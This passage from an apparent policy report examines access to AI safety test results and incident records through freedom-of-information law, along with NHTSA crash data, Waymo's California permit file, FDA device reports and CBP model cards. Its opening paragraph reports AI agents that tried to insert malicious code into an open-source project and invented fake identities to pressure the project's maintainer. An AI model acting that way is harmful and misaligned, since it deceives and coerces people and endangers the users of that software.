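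The institute has also published an incident report about its own work. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) described the incident on 6 August, about a week after the institute found the problem. During a routine test, agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and had created fake online identities to press its maintainer to approve the code. In October the institute published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved this way. The public learned of the incident much sooner than it would have from a confidential filing in California, but people would still have to request the test transcripts and any correspondence with the developers.

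The two institutes' joint report of July 2026 on Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows that they now give results for top American models without naming the models. Shen (2026) pointed out the missing names in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. CAISI (2026) describes two tests. The first used 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The second was a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps.

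The testers ran the American models with some safeguards switched off, which presumably required the developers' help because the public versions do not allow it. That may be why the report names the Chinese models and not the American ones. But AISI had already announced that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks. A British authority that wanted to withhold the names would have to take such announcements into account, because the ICO advises authorities to consider what is already public when they assess harm.

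Ministers say less about the institute's tests than the institute does. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the institute had tested the latest models from four American companies before release. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered for the government that it gives no "running commentary" on which models it tests, for commercial and security reasons, but that the institute aims to publish results where possible. In March a member asked what information his department held on the institute's assessment of xAI's model. Narayan (2026), in *Grok*, gave much the same answer but did not mention publishing results.

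The government has not kept to this line. In September a Cabinet Office spokesperson volunteered that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Under the ICO's guidance, an authority that refuses to confirm or deny holding requested information should do so consistently. The authority also needs an exemption that covers the refusal and normally has to weigh the public interest in confirming, whereas a minister answering a parliamentary question does not have to do either.

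### The instruction to CAISI

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June 2026 that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. The article, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on people familiar with the matter. They said the officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and that the halt was to last while agencies carried out the executive order the president had signed the week before. White House officials also had CAISI take down its May announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and xAI. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, saying that the whole administration was working closely together.

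Members of Congress from both parties objected, relying on press reports, not an official text. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish as much as possible, arguing that open findings help researchers and warn businesses about insecure Chinese models. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to justify blocking the reports. He said CAISI had reportedly also stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although it was supposed to publish such work "as appropriate" under the president's AI Action Plan.

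The halt was not complete. The Kimi K3 report appeared on 23 July, and CAISI updated it on 12 August. Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models or for joint work. AISI posted the same findings on its own website, so they would have been public even if CAISI had not published them. By November, however, CAISI had stopped publishing research and had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and two former officials said its staff now reported informally to a White House office.

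CAISI would need a FOIA exemption to withhold a finished evaluation, even under an instruction not to publish it. Exemption 4 would cover technical details that the developer supplied, but generally not the scores that CAISI's own staff measured. CAISI could claim that Exemption 5 covers an evaluation because it was advice to other agencies before a decision, but it would have to separate the advice from the factual findings.

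The legal form of the testing agreement could change this. If it is a cooperative research agreement, the confidentiality provision for such research lets a government laboratory protect even its own findings for up to five years, if they would have counted as confidential commercial information had the company supplied them. A requester who wants CAISI's test scores should also ask for the agreement to find out whether it is of this type.

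Newer assessments may be harder to obtain because the June order moved tests of hacking ability into a classified process. Budd notes that the order also let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The new process does not by itself make older evaluations classified.

The instruction may also be a record. An email from Cairncross's office telling CAISI to stop publishing would be a decision, so the deliberative privilege should not protect it. The government might still claim presidential privilege. If officials gave the instruction by telephone, the only records would be any notes the staff took.

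### A British test result sent abroad

If AISI finds that an American company's model can carry out a cyberattack with little human help, and wants to send its report to CAISI and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, it must first check its agreement with the developer. The 2024 memorandum provides for the British and American institutes to share information in accordance with their contracts as well as national law, so a developer can use its contract to limit what an ally receives. If AISI sends the report, each country's access law applies to the copy its government holds.

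Section 27 of Britain's Freedom of Information Act contains two protections, and the one in section 27(2) covers confidential information that Britain obtained from another state. AISI wrote this report, so section 27(2) does not cover it, but would cover comments that CAISI sent back in confidence. Those comments are confidential only while the terms on which Britain received them require secrecy, or while the United States can reasonably expect it. American consent to release would normally end the protection. Without consent, the public interest test still applies, although breaking another government's confidence weighs heavily against disclosure.

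To withhold the report itself on diplomatic grounds, AISI would have to show under section 27(1) that release would harm, or would be likely to harm, Britain's relations with another state or its interests abroad. This can be fairly easy to show. In *Campaign Against the Arms Trade v. Information Commissioner* (2008), the Information Tribunal upheld the secrecy of British memoranda with Saudi Arabia on arms sales. It held that harm could include the need for a diplomatic effort to limit damage that would not otherwise have arisen. The American government might well protest if Britain disclosed a weakness in an unreleased American model, but it would have much less reason to protest over a benchmark score for a model that anyone can buy. Even if AISI showed harm, it would still have to weigh the public interest.

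Section 23 is much stricter, giving absolute protection to information that comes from, or relates to, the security and intelligence bodies. One of these is GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which includes the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute works with that centre, so any passage giving the centre's views would stay secret whatever the public interest.

The US has no counterpart to section 27, and the main protection for CAISI's copy is classification. Under the 2009 classification order, officials presume that unauthorised disclosure of foreign government information damages national security, if the foreign government expected the information to be kept confidential. The order also treats American results from a joint arrangement as foreign government information if the arrangement requires secrecy. But the presumption alone does not protect an unclassified British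 report in CAISI's files, because an official still has to classify it.

Two other American exemptions offer limited protection. Exemption 3 covers foreign governments' sensitive information through a defence statute that applies to the Defense and Energy departments and the Coast Guard, but not to Commerce. The same ten pages might therefore be exempt at the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, but partly open at CAISI. Exemption 5 covers memoranda between or within agencies, and in *Lucaj v. FBI* (2017) a federal appeals court refused to extend it to documents the Justice Department had sent to foreign governments. By that reasoning, emails between the two institutes would not qualify either.

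Canadian law is the strictest. If the Canadian institute obtained the report in confidence, section 13 requires it to refuse a request, even if disclosure would do no harm or would serve the public interest. The special rule on government product testing does not change this, because it limits only the commercial exemption and covers only tests by or for Canadian institutions.

If the British government consented to disclosure or the report were published in Britain, the ban would lift and the Canadian institute could decide whether to release the report. The Federal Court of Appeal held in *Ruby v. Canada* (2000), which concerned a nearly identical clause in the Privacy Act, that an institution must make reasonable efforts to seek the other government's consent. A requester can therefore ask the Canadian institute whether it sought British consent. Requesting the report directly from the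 British authority would often be quicker. Anyone in the world may use the British Act, and its section 27(2) would not protect the British institute's own report.

If Britain published its report, Canada's mandatory bar would end, and the US defence statute would no longer apply, because it requires the foreign government to be withholding the information too. But the copy in American files could in principle stay classified, because the federal appeals court in Washington held in *Mobley v. CIA* (2015) that a foreign government cannot waive an American agency's right to claim an exemption. However, officials would find it hard to explain what further damage releasing that copy could do.

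| Who holds the British report | Main intergovernmental protection | What could open the report |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Section 27(1) | No likely harm to relations, or a stronger public interest in release |
| CAISI | Exemption 1, if an official has classified the report | An error in classification, or unclassified passages |
| NSA | Exemption 1, or Exemption 3 through the defence statute | For the defence statute, British publication; Exemption 1 may still apply |
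| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Section 13 | British consent or publication |
| European Commission | Article 4(1)(a), international relations | No foreseeable harm to those relations |

Canada has a separate exemption for federal–provincial affairs. If Ottawa consulted the provinces about the British findings, section 14 would let it withhold records whose release could reasonably be expected to injure those affairs, such as records of Ottawa's negotiating strategy. Unlike section 13, section 14 requires a harm test and leaves officials free to release the record anyway. Information that a province sent to Ottawa in confidence falls under section 13. A requester might also ask the province for the records. Ontario's access law, for example, lets a compelling public interest override its exemption for relations with other governments.

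EU member states have more control than others over the release of documents they supply. If a German body gave the Commission a test report, Germany could ask the Commission under Article 4(5) of the access regulation not to release it without German agreement. The 2007 Swedish judgment requires a member state to base its objection on one of the regulation's exemptions. If Germany did not, the Commission would have to decide for itself whether one applied. If Germany did, the Commission would need only to verify that it had stated its reasons, as the Court held in *IFAW v. Commission* (2012). Where the reason was commercial, an overriding public interest could still require release.

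Britain lost that power to object when it left the EU. The Commission would consult Britain as an outside party, and could refuse a request if release would harm international relations. Documents classified as confidential or above on security or defence grounds have stronger protection, because an institution may release them only with the originator's consent.

### What requesters have asked for

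British authorities have published several answers to requests about the institute's events and partners. When the institute announced an invitation-only conference on AI safety in 2024, someone asked for the selection criteria, the budget and the names of the people or organisations invited. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) replied within a week. In its *Response* (2024), it gave the criteria and said that the institute had not yet set the budget for its own attendance. It withheld individuals' names as personal data and did not list the organisations. A company's name is not personal data, so the requester could reasonably have challenged that omission.

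In another request, a consultancy asked what had come of the government's memorandum with OpenAI. The department answered that it had run no trials under the memorandum in the seven months since the announcement, according to UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026). A narrow factual question like this is hard to refuse because the answer reveals no test methods or company secrets.

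When asked for its messages with the UK Government about the 2023 AI safety summit, the Scottish Government released most of the requested material (*Correspondence relating to the UK Government's AI safety summit*). It cited exemptions for frank advice, confidential communications and personal data, but not the Scottish exemption for relations within the UK.

Officials have been more cautious about records that might expose companies' weaknesses. In response to a request about meetings with the technology industry, the UK government argued that hostile actors could combine the information with public material to piece together the firms' capabilities and vulnerabilities. This "mosaic" argument would be stronger against releasing test transcripts than against releasing a list of old assessments.

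None of these requesters asked for a test report or a binding agreement with a developer. The government has published its memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but these are statements of intent. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* is voluntary and leaves in place any binding agreements, which are more likely to contain the rules on confidentiality and publication. A developer would probably claim that such an agreement was confidential, but in *Derry City Council v. Information Commissioner* (2006) the Information Tribunal held that a negotiated contract was not information "obtained" from the other party. Section 41 therefore does not cover most of the text, though the government could still rely on section 43, which has a public interest test.

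Requesters may have to write to two departments because, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*, the institute has moved to the Cabinet Office. Asking for completed reports on models already on sale would also help, because the authority would have little reason to refuse to confirm that it holds those reports.

### Whether developers and allies would stop sharing

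Officials defend secrecy partly by arguing that companies would stop providing models if the institutes disclosed too much. Neither institute can force a developer to cooperate, so the risk is real. Anthropic reportedly declined to give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before the launch on 1 September 2026, although it gave similar American organisations access. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Weeks earlier, the institute had published its report on an incident involving an Anthropic model.

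That timing proves little, because Anthropic has not explained its decision. The US had temporarily restricted foreign access to Mythos 5 in June, and British officials saw the refusal as part of a wider protectionist shift, according to ITPro. OpenAI's conduct is evidence against the claim, because OpenAI still let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release even though the August incident report also involved its models.

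American experience is less informative. All five leading developers signed or renewed agreements with CAISI while it was still publishing, and OpenAI later asked for it to have more resources and responsibilities. But CAISI had said little in public about their models since 2024, so the developers had little reason to fear publicity. Developers might also accept a public summary written by testers but object to a requester obtaining the full internal report.

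The argument about allies is stronger when one government wants to release another's confidential work without asking. It does not apply when both agree to publish, as happened with Kimi K3. Canada's consent rule protects an ally completely, but it also lets a foreign government decide what Canadians may read about a risk that affects them too.

Those who favour disclosure point out that governments set up these bodies to inform the public. The UK government promised in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that its institute "will make its work available to the world". The Associated Press compares CAISI with the US road safety agency, which crashes cars and publishes the results. It also reports that critics fear officials might alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, because CAISI staff answer informally to the White House. Others expect the closer connection to the White House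 to bring CAISI more attention and funding. Its $10 million annual allocation is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

Parliament cannot always fill the gap. In July 2026, the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI and work. In September, Byrne (2026) complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the institute had taken almost two months to respond and had then proposed a date when members would be away.

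These arguments are most useful to requesters in Britain, where the Information Commissioner could weigh them against commercial or diplomatic harm. The Commissioner might well order AISI to release year-old test scores but let it withhold the attack prompts.

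## Self-driving vehicle crash reports and safety files in the United States

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has collected incident reports about automated driving since 2021. It publishes most of what it receives, unlike California's emergency services office, which keeps frontier AI developers' reports secret. But companies can ask NHTSA to redact three fields, and Tesla did this so routinely that the Washington Post sued for the missing text.

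### What companies must report

The federal vehicle safety law, the Safety Act, lets NHTSA order companies to file reports. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) applied that power to automated driving on 29 June 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), has been in force since 16 June 2025 and requires reports until April 2028.

The order applies to the companies on an attached list, which includes Ford, General Motors, suppliers such as Nvidia, and start-ups that have only prototypes on the road. It covers Level 2 driver assistance, in which the car steers, brakes and accelerates while a human keeps watch, and automated driving systems at Levels 3 to 5, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving features in customers' cars are Level 2, and Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4.

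A company must report a crash if the system was running at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. The company does not have to decide whether its software was at fault, and it cannot wait to confirm the facts, because a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit counts as notice. It has five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or an air bag inflated. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also covers crashes in which any vehicle had to be towed, and companies must file monthly reports of most smaller collisions that damage property.

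These triggers leave much less to a company's judgment than SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which depends on questions such as whether a model's deception showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The penalties are also heavier. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

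The 2025 amendment eased some reporting duties. Before it, companies had one day to send a first report of the most serious crashes, and a Level 2 crash was reportable if a vehicle needed a tow. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm Sidley, notes that the order kept its basic structure, despite speculation that the new administration would repeal it.

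### The three fields a company may mark as confidential

NHTSA's order is meant to prevent most disputes over secrecy. The agency determined that most of the form contains no confidential business information, because police forces and NHTSA's own crash databases already make such facts widely available. It tells companies that it will publish these fields and gives no assurance of privacy, citing *Argus Leader*, the 2019 decision that made such assurances important under Exemption 4.

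A company may claim confidentiality only for the automation system's version, the narrative, and whether the vehicle was within its "operational design domain" at the time of the crash. That domain is the set of conditions, such as road types, speeds and weather, for which the company designed the system. The company does not have to describe the domain on the form.

To claim that information in a crash report is confidential, a company ticks a box beside the field. In the narrative, it must also put brackets around the words it wants to protect, which the reporting portal replaces with a redaction notice in the public version. The company must then email NHTSA's lawyers a letter justifying the claim, a certificate, and redacted and unredacted copies of the report. In its order, NHTSA asks companies to keep claims narrow and warns that it may reject them.

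The Safety Act also lets NHTSA disclose even confidential business information to the public if it decides that disclosure is necessary to reduce crashes, deaths and injuries. FOIA contains no such override. However, NHTSA decides whether to use this power, and a requester cannot easily force it to do so.

Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports renewing the collection but objects to all three exceptions. The organisation is particularly concerned about the narrative, which can show researchers how a crash happened.

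### A crash record, field by field

NHTSA report 13781-17015, from September 2026, shows why the narrative matters. Its main public details are in *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, an entry in The Machine Record, an online incident registry.

| Field | Public entry | Who may withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Tesla Model Y | Nobody |
| Type of system | Automated driving system | Nobody |
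| Date | September 2026, with no day | NHTSA leaves out the day |
| City and state | Dallas, Texas | Nobody |
| Address and coordinates | Not published | NHTSA, on privacy grounds |
| Crash with | Other fixed object | Nobody |
| Highest injury alleged | Minor, with hospitalisation | Nobody |
| Narrative | The car drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph with two riders aboard; one said they had sought medical care | Tesla, if NHTSA accepts its claim |

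Without the narrative in the last row, a reader would probably conclude that a robotaxi had hit an obstacle and put someone in hospital. The narrative describes a pothole and an injury that the rider reported. Here the full text makes Tesla look better, but in other cases it reveals failures that are missing from the coded fields.

NHTSA notes that companies sometimes classified driver assistance as automated driving in their crash reports, or the reverse, and that it is working with them to correct this. More than one company may report the same crash. The data also omit the number of miles each fleet drove, so a company may report more crashes only because it runs more cars.

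### The Washington Post's suit

The Post's publisher, WP Company, sued NHTSA in the federal district court in Washington in May 2024, according to the docket on Law360. It had requested records on the safety of cars with driver assistance, and the dispute came to centre on the crash data that NHTSA had withheld: the hardware and software versions, the narratives, the answers about operating conditions, and the exact locations of crashes.

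Tesla joined the case to defend the redactions. It argued that rivals could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, as The Drive's *Elon Musk's Tesla Cries Competitive Harm Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure* reported in June 2025. If every crash carried a version number, a competitor could try to work out which releases had improved and where Tesla still had trouble. But buyers and safety researchers would want the same information for the same purpose, which weakens the argument. Tesla's argument mixes harm from competitors using the information with harm from customers being put off. Before 2019, the federal appeals court in Washington counted only the first kind.

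NHTSA also defended the redactions, relying on the confidentiality claims it had accepted from manufacturers. On 25 March 2026, the court granted summary judgment in part to NHTSA and Tesla. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026) summarises the ruling.

| Withheld information | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Tesla's hardware and software versions | NHTSA may withhold them |
| Tesla's narratives | NHTSA may withhold them |
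| Tesla's answers on operating conditions | Undecided, because the parties dispute whether release would cause harm |
| Other manufacturers' information | NHTSA had not justified withholding it |
| Exact crash locations | Undecided, because the court needed to know more about the privacy interests |

On confidentiality, the court looked at how each company treats its own information and gave no weight to industry custom. NHTSA relied on the manufacturers' requests for confidential treatment and its own decisions to grant them, but the court held that these were not enough by themselves. Tesla's own evidence filled the gaps for most of its fields but did not help NHTSA justify the other manufacturers' redactions. An AI company that wants to keep a government filing secret may therefore have to explain its practices in court, even if the agency supports secrecy.

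The Post argued that some of this data was already public because Tesla owners can see it on a touch screen or phone app. The court disagreed because one driver's view of one car did not make the collected data public. Another judge of the same court had been similarly strict six months earlier. The Department of Justice's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025) summarises that case, in which a requester cited news stories and leaks to argue that Tesla's information was no longer secret. The judge upheld NHTSA's withholding because the press had published similar but not identical information.

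NHTSA had granted Tesla's requests "routinely", with few exceptions, and the court held that this also gave Tesla a reasonable basis for relying on secrecy. The court therefore gave less weight to the order's warning that claims may fail than to years of approvals. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), sent in December in a separate defect investigation, also relied on NHTSA's past practice. A new AI regulator that accepts every confidentiality claim in its first years, perhaps because it has few staff to check them, could weaken its own power to publish.

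The ruling also bears on the disagreement among courts over whether the foreseeable-harm rule adds anything to Exemption 4. The judge required genuine harm to the company's economic or business interests, as the appeals court in New York had in *Seife*. According to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026), the versions and narratives met that test, but NHTSA had not shown that releasing the operating-conditions data would cause harm. A rival seems unlikely to learn much from a single yes-or-no answer, but thousands of answers combined with crash locations might let it map where Tesla thinks its system works.

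Under the test the judge applied, a court also considers whether release would discourage other companies from submitting similar information. This makes sense for voluntary filings, but carmakers must file these reports, and NHTSA can seek penalties for incomplete ones.

### What Tesla has published since the ruling

Waymo and Zoox, which run competing robotaxi services, disclose most of their crash narratives. A typical Waymo narrative gives the city, each vehicle's movements and the point of contact, with the street names and exact date redacted. This severance suggests that a company can describe a collision without revealing how its software works. Tesla could answer that its secrets differ from Waymo's, and the court accepted that each company's own practice decides the matter.

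Tesla has since changed its practice, but only for robotaxis. In May 2026, less than two months after the ruling, NHTSA's data included robotaxi narratives that Tesla had previously asked it to redact. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin in which a remote operator was driving the car. In July 2025 an operator took over at a safety monitor's request, sped up, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026 another operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. These crashes suggest problems with remote driving, which a regulator might handle differently from a software fault. The Dallas pothole report shows that Tesla was still leaving robotaxi narratives unredacted in September.

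Tesla was still redacting explanations of crashes involving customers' cars. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that two fatal US crashes involved Teslas that were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged, and that Tesla had redacted the reasons. The Dutch file on the system is also closed to the public. Driver-assistance crashes are the ones that injured customers and bereaved families sue over, which may help explain the difference, but the risk of lawsuits is not a ground for secrecy under Exemption 4.

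The change gives requesters a new argument. The March ruling rested on Tesla's custom of keeping narratives private, but Tesla now publishes narratives about its most advanced service. It would have to explain why publishing a similar narrative about a customer's car would help its rivals when publishing one about a robotaxi does no harm. Tesla might respond that it has far more customer data, tied to many software versions, but that is a better reason to withhold the software version than the narrative.

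Material that NHTSA collects after a crash report is usually harder to obtain than the report. On 3 March 2026 the agency asked Tesla for data on eight crashes reported under the order. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), dated 9 March, sought protection for everything the company had marked as confidential in its reply. NHTSA published that letter, so the public can at least see that a claim exists. In November, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Tesla had answered 21 questions from NHTSA about its new Cybercab, and that the public version of its answer contained no information. The order's limit of three confidential fields does not apply to such answers, so Tesla's claims could be much broader.

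### Privacy, from crash locations to chatbot conversations

A crash report can identify a person without naming anyone. A reader could match the street corner and month of a crash with a police report or a local news story. Insurers and data brokers can link a car's unique vehicle identification number to its owner, so NHTSA's public database of consumer complaints shows only the first 11 of the number's 17 characters. A report's narrative may also mention a driver's illness or a child in the back seat.

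Exemption 6 of the Freedom of Information Act covers far more than personnel and medical files, because the Supreme Court has read the phrase "similar files" to include almost any government record about a particular person. When a court weighs privacy against the public interest, the public interest depends only on how much the record would show about what the government is doing. Evidence that a regulator ignored a string of crashes at similar junctions would therefore count in favor of disclosure, but curiosity about the driver would not.

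In the Post's case, the judge thought the privacy interest in the location data was "at most, barely greater than *de minimis*" (trivial) because the spreadsheet did not itself identify anyone. The judge found the public interest "not insignificant" but would not order release until the parties had explained the privacy interests more fully. NHTSA might, for example, try to show how easily someone could trace a driver from an address. In *Department of the Air Force v. Rose* (1976), a dispute over disciplinary case summaries at a military academy, the Supreme Court held that the exemption requires more than "mere possibilities" of an invasion of privacy. It approved releasing the summaries with identifying details removed.

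The same problem is much worse with chatbot conversations. Suppose a developer sends a federal agency an incident report about a model that encouraged a user to stop taking medication, and attaches the transcript. The user may have described a diagnosis, a marriage and a job, and mentioned relatives who never used the product. Officials can delete the names, but the rest may still identify the user to anyone who knows them. The model's replies need the same care, since chatbots often repeat what users tell them.

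Two older cases show how widely the outcome could vary. In the first, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention withheld all the free-text answers people had given about their health after a Covid-19 vaccine. It did so because many contained names, birthdates or social security numbers, and it said it lacked the staff to check them by hand. According to ASAP's *Sunshine Week Case Law Developments* (2025), a training paper from a society of access professionals, the court ordered the agency to remove the personal details and release the rest. Each answer had at most 250 characters, most averaged about 35, and only 7% contained such details.

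In the other case, a safety group wanted 199 hours of video of truck drivers' faces from a government fatigue study. Midpage's *Advocates for Highway Auto Safety* (2011) notes that officials could not hide the drivers' identities without destroying the value of the tapes, because the useful information was in their faces. Most chatbot transcripts fall between these cases. Officials could easily remove identifying details from a two-line exchange about a wrong dose, but months of confessional messages might be as impossible to anonymise as the videos.

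In 2025 the magazine WIRED obtained 200 complaints that mentioned ChatGPT from the Federal Trade Commission. Some came from people who thought the chatbot had fed their own or a relative's delusions. People had chosen to send these short accounts to the government, but a user might not know that a developer had included their conversation in a report.

The layout of a report will often determine how much of it the public sees. If a form has separate fields for the model version, the type of harm, the safeguard that failed and the transcript, an agency can withhold the transcript and release the rest. Separating out the exempt passages is slower when the developer mixes quotations into a long narrative, and officials will be tempted to withhold the whole report.

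A user can ask for their own conversation or consent to its release, which removes most of the privacy objection. The user's own privacy claim is weaker after death, but in *National Archives v. Favish* (2004) the Supreme Court kept photographs of a dead official's body secret to protect his family's privacy. A developer might also cite its users' privacy to oppose releasing an embarrassing transcript. The agency should then ask whether deleting parts of the transcript would protect the user just as well.

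### Waymo's application to California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may run driverless cars on public streets. Waymo applied for a deployment permit in early 2021 and marked both its application and its answers to the DMV's follow-up questions as confidential. On 18 October the DMV told the company that someone had requested the file under the California Public Records Act.

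The DMV invited Waymo to propose redactions and sent the requester the redacted records. According to Techwire, large sections were blacked out, including some of the DMV's questions in full. The requester, whose identity never became public, challenged the redactions. Waymo agreed to release more text, but the DMV said it would hand over everything unless a court ordered it not to. Waymo sued in the Sacramento County Superior Court on 21 January 2022.

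The remaining redactions covered how Waymo's emergency backup system works, how the company assesses and corrects the circumstances that lead to collisions, and how its cars drive in certain conditions (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Sues the California DMV to Keep Driverless Crash Data Secret*, 2022). Waymo also wanted to keep secret how its cars interact with support staff. The article's headline is broader than the redactions, because the collision material concerned Waymo's methods of analysis, and the DMV separately publishes the reports that companies must file after autonomous vehicle collisions.

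In *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022), Judge Shelleyanne Chang of Sacramento County Superior Court granted Waymo a preliminary injunction on 22 February. The Public Records Act exempts records that another law protects, and California's Evidence Code lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it, unless secrecy would "tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice". Waymo had supplied detailed sworn statements explaining why each redaction was needed. The judge saw no evidence of fraud or injustice and thought Waymo was very likely to win.

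The DMV filed a notice that it did not oppose the injunction, and the requester never appeared. The Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022) called the requester's absence a key factor. Without the requester, the judge had no reason to think that delay would harm the public, and nobody argued that hiding a safety method from passengers and pedestrians might itself be an injustice. The order is therefore a weak precedent on what counts as a trade secret in AI safety files. It is more useful as a warning to requesters that they have to appear in court if a company sues. The title of O'Hagan Meyer's *Superior Court Decision Provides Roadmap for Protecting Trade Secret Information* (2022) presents the decision as a guide for companies.

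Waymo's file closely resembles a safety case. The company told a regulator that its cars could drive safely in stated conditions, explained what would happen if something failed, and answered the regulator's objections. The parts Waymo kept secret were mainly explanations, such as how the backup works and how staff learn from a collision. A frontier developer would probably divide its safety case the same way, publishing the claim that a safeguard stops dangerous requests but withholding the safeguard's design and the tests behind the claim.

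That division protects real engineering secrets, but it leaves the public with assertions it cannot check. The DMV's questions should be treated separately. A question that quotes Waymo's design might reveal a secret, but a question about what the car does when a sensor fails reveals only what worried the regulator. If officials release questions of the second kind, outsiders can at least judge how hard the regulator pressed the company.

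### Medical device reports with the names removed

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports about medical devices, including those that use AI, and publishes them with much less argument over narratives. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. They normally have 30 days to report, or five working days if the public needs urgent protection. Hospitals must also report, and patients and doctors can choose to. The FDA receives more than two million reports a year and puts them in a searchable database called MAUDE.

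Before FDA staff release a report, the agency's rules require them to delete patients' identifying details, the names of people who reported voluntarily, and trade secrets or confidential commercial information. The manufacturer's name, the device, the type of event and a written account normally remain. Federal law also generally keeps hospitals' reports out of private lawsuits. The system reduces the legal risk of reporting without hiding what happened, which is relevant to the argument that companies will report candidly only in secret.

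The FDA has not always followed its own model. For years it let makers of some devices send summaries of many incidents to a database that the public could not search. In 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that makers had reported more than a million incidents there since 2016, and the agency ended the programme and released the old data.

Published reports are not necessarily informative, however. In a 2024 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Handley and colleagues read 429 reports about AI-enabled medical devices. They judged that 108, about a quarter, were potentially related to the AI. Another 148, just over a third, did not contain enough information to tell.

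In a 2025 paper in the same journal, Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports to 823 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023, and found that a handful of devices accounted for nearly all the reports. The other devices probably had problems that nobody reported. A cracked casing is easy to notice, but a doctor may never learn that an algorithm missed a tumour, or that its accuracy fell when the hospital bought a new scanner.

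NHTSA's order avoids part of this problem because it relies on visible events, such as an inflated air bag, whether or not the software caused them. The FDA's rules require a report when information reasonably suggests that the device may have caused or contributed to the harm, so someone must first suspect the device. Reports about chatbots would face the same difficulty, since a user's hospital admission rarely comes with evidence of what the model said. A regulator could borrow from both systems by using a visible trigger, such as a death or hospital admission soon after heavy use, and asking for the model version and the safeguards in force in separate fields that it can publish.

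## Model cards and fairness tests held by public agencies: US border protection and UK welfare

Carmakers and AI developers write the documents they send to regulators, so disputes over those documents mostly concern commercial secrets. When an agency runs an AI system itself, its officials usually argue instead that releasing the system's documentation could help people evade the law. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) gave this reason for blacking out most of two model cards. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays welfare benefits, gave it for hiding parts of a test for bias.

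### The border protection model cards

FedScoop, a news site on government technology, obtained CBP's model cards through a FOIA request. The cards describe a passport anomaly model, which helps officers pick out passports that may need a closer look, and a commodity detection model, which predicts the classification code for goods from an image. According to FedScoop's *Customs and Border Protection says AI model cards are ‘law enforcement privileged’*, CBP blacked out almost everything. The redactions included the passport model's technical make-up, the details it checks and its performance, as well as the commodity model's training data and even its intended use.

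CBP released one page of the passport documents with few redactions. It lists the details the model checks: passport number, issue date, date of birth and country of issue. It also names the four statistical methods the model combines, including logistic regression, a standard way of estimating a probability from several inputs. CBP uses a separate combination for each of 64 "passport models" and draws on its passenger screening system, the passports' electronic chips and visa data. FedScoop could not tell why CBP had released this page and redacted the rest.

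A CBP spokesperson said the redactions protected the models' methods and weaknesses. If CBP disclosed how it builds, trains and applies the models, adversaries could learn to evade them and the models would become obsolete.

### Testing Exemption 7(E) against a model card

CBP relied on FOIA's Exemption 7(E), which protects techniques, procedures and guidelines for investigations or prosecutions in records compiled for law enforcement purposes. For guidelines, the agency must show that release "could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law". The federal appeals court in Washington also applies that condition to techniques, but the one in New York does not.

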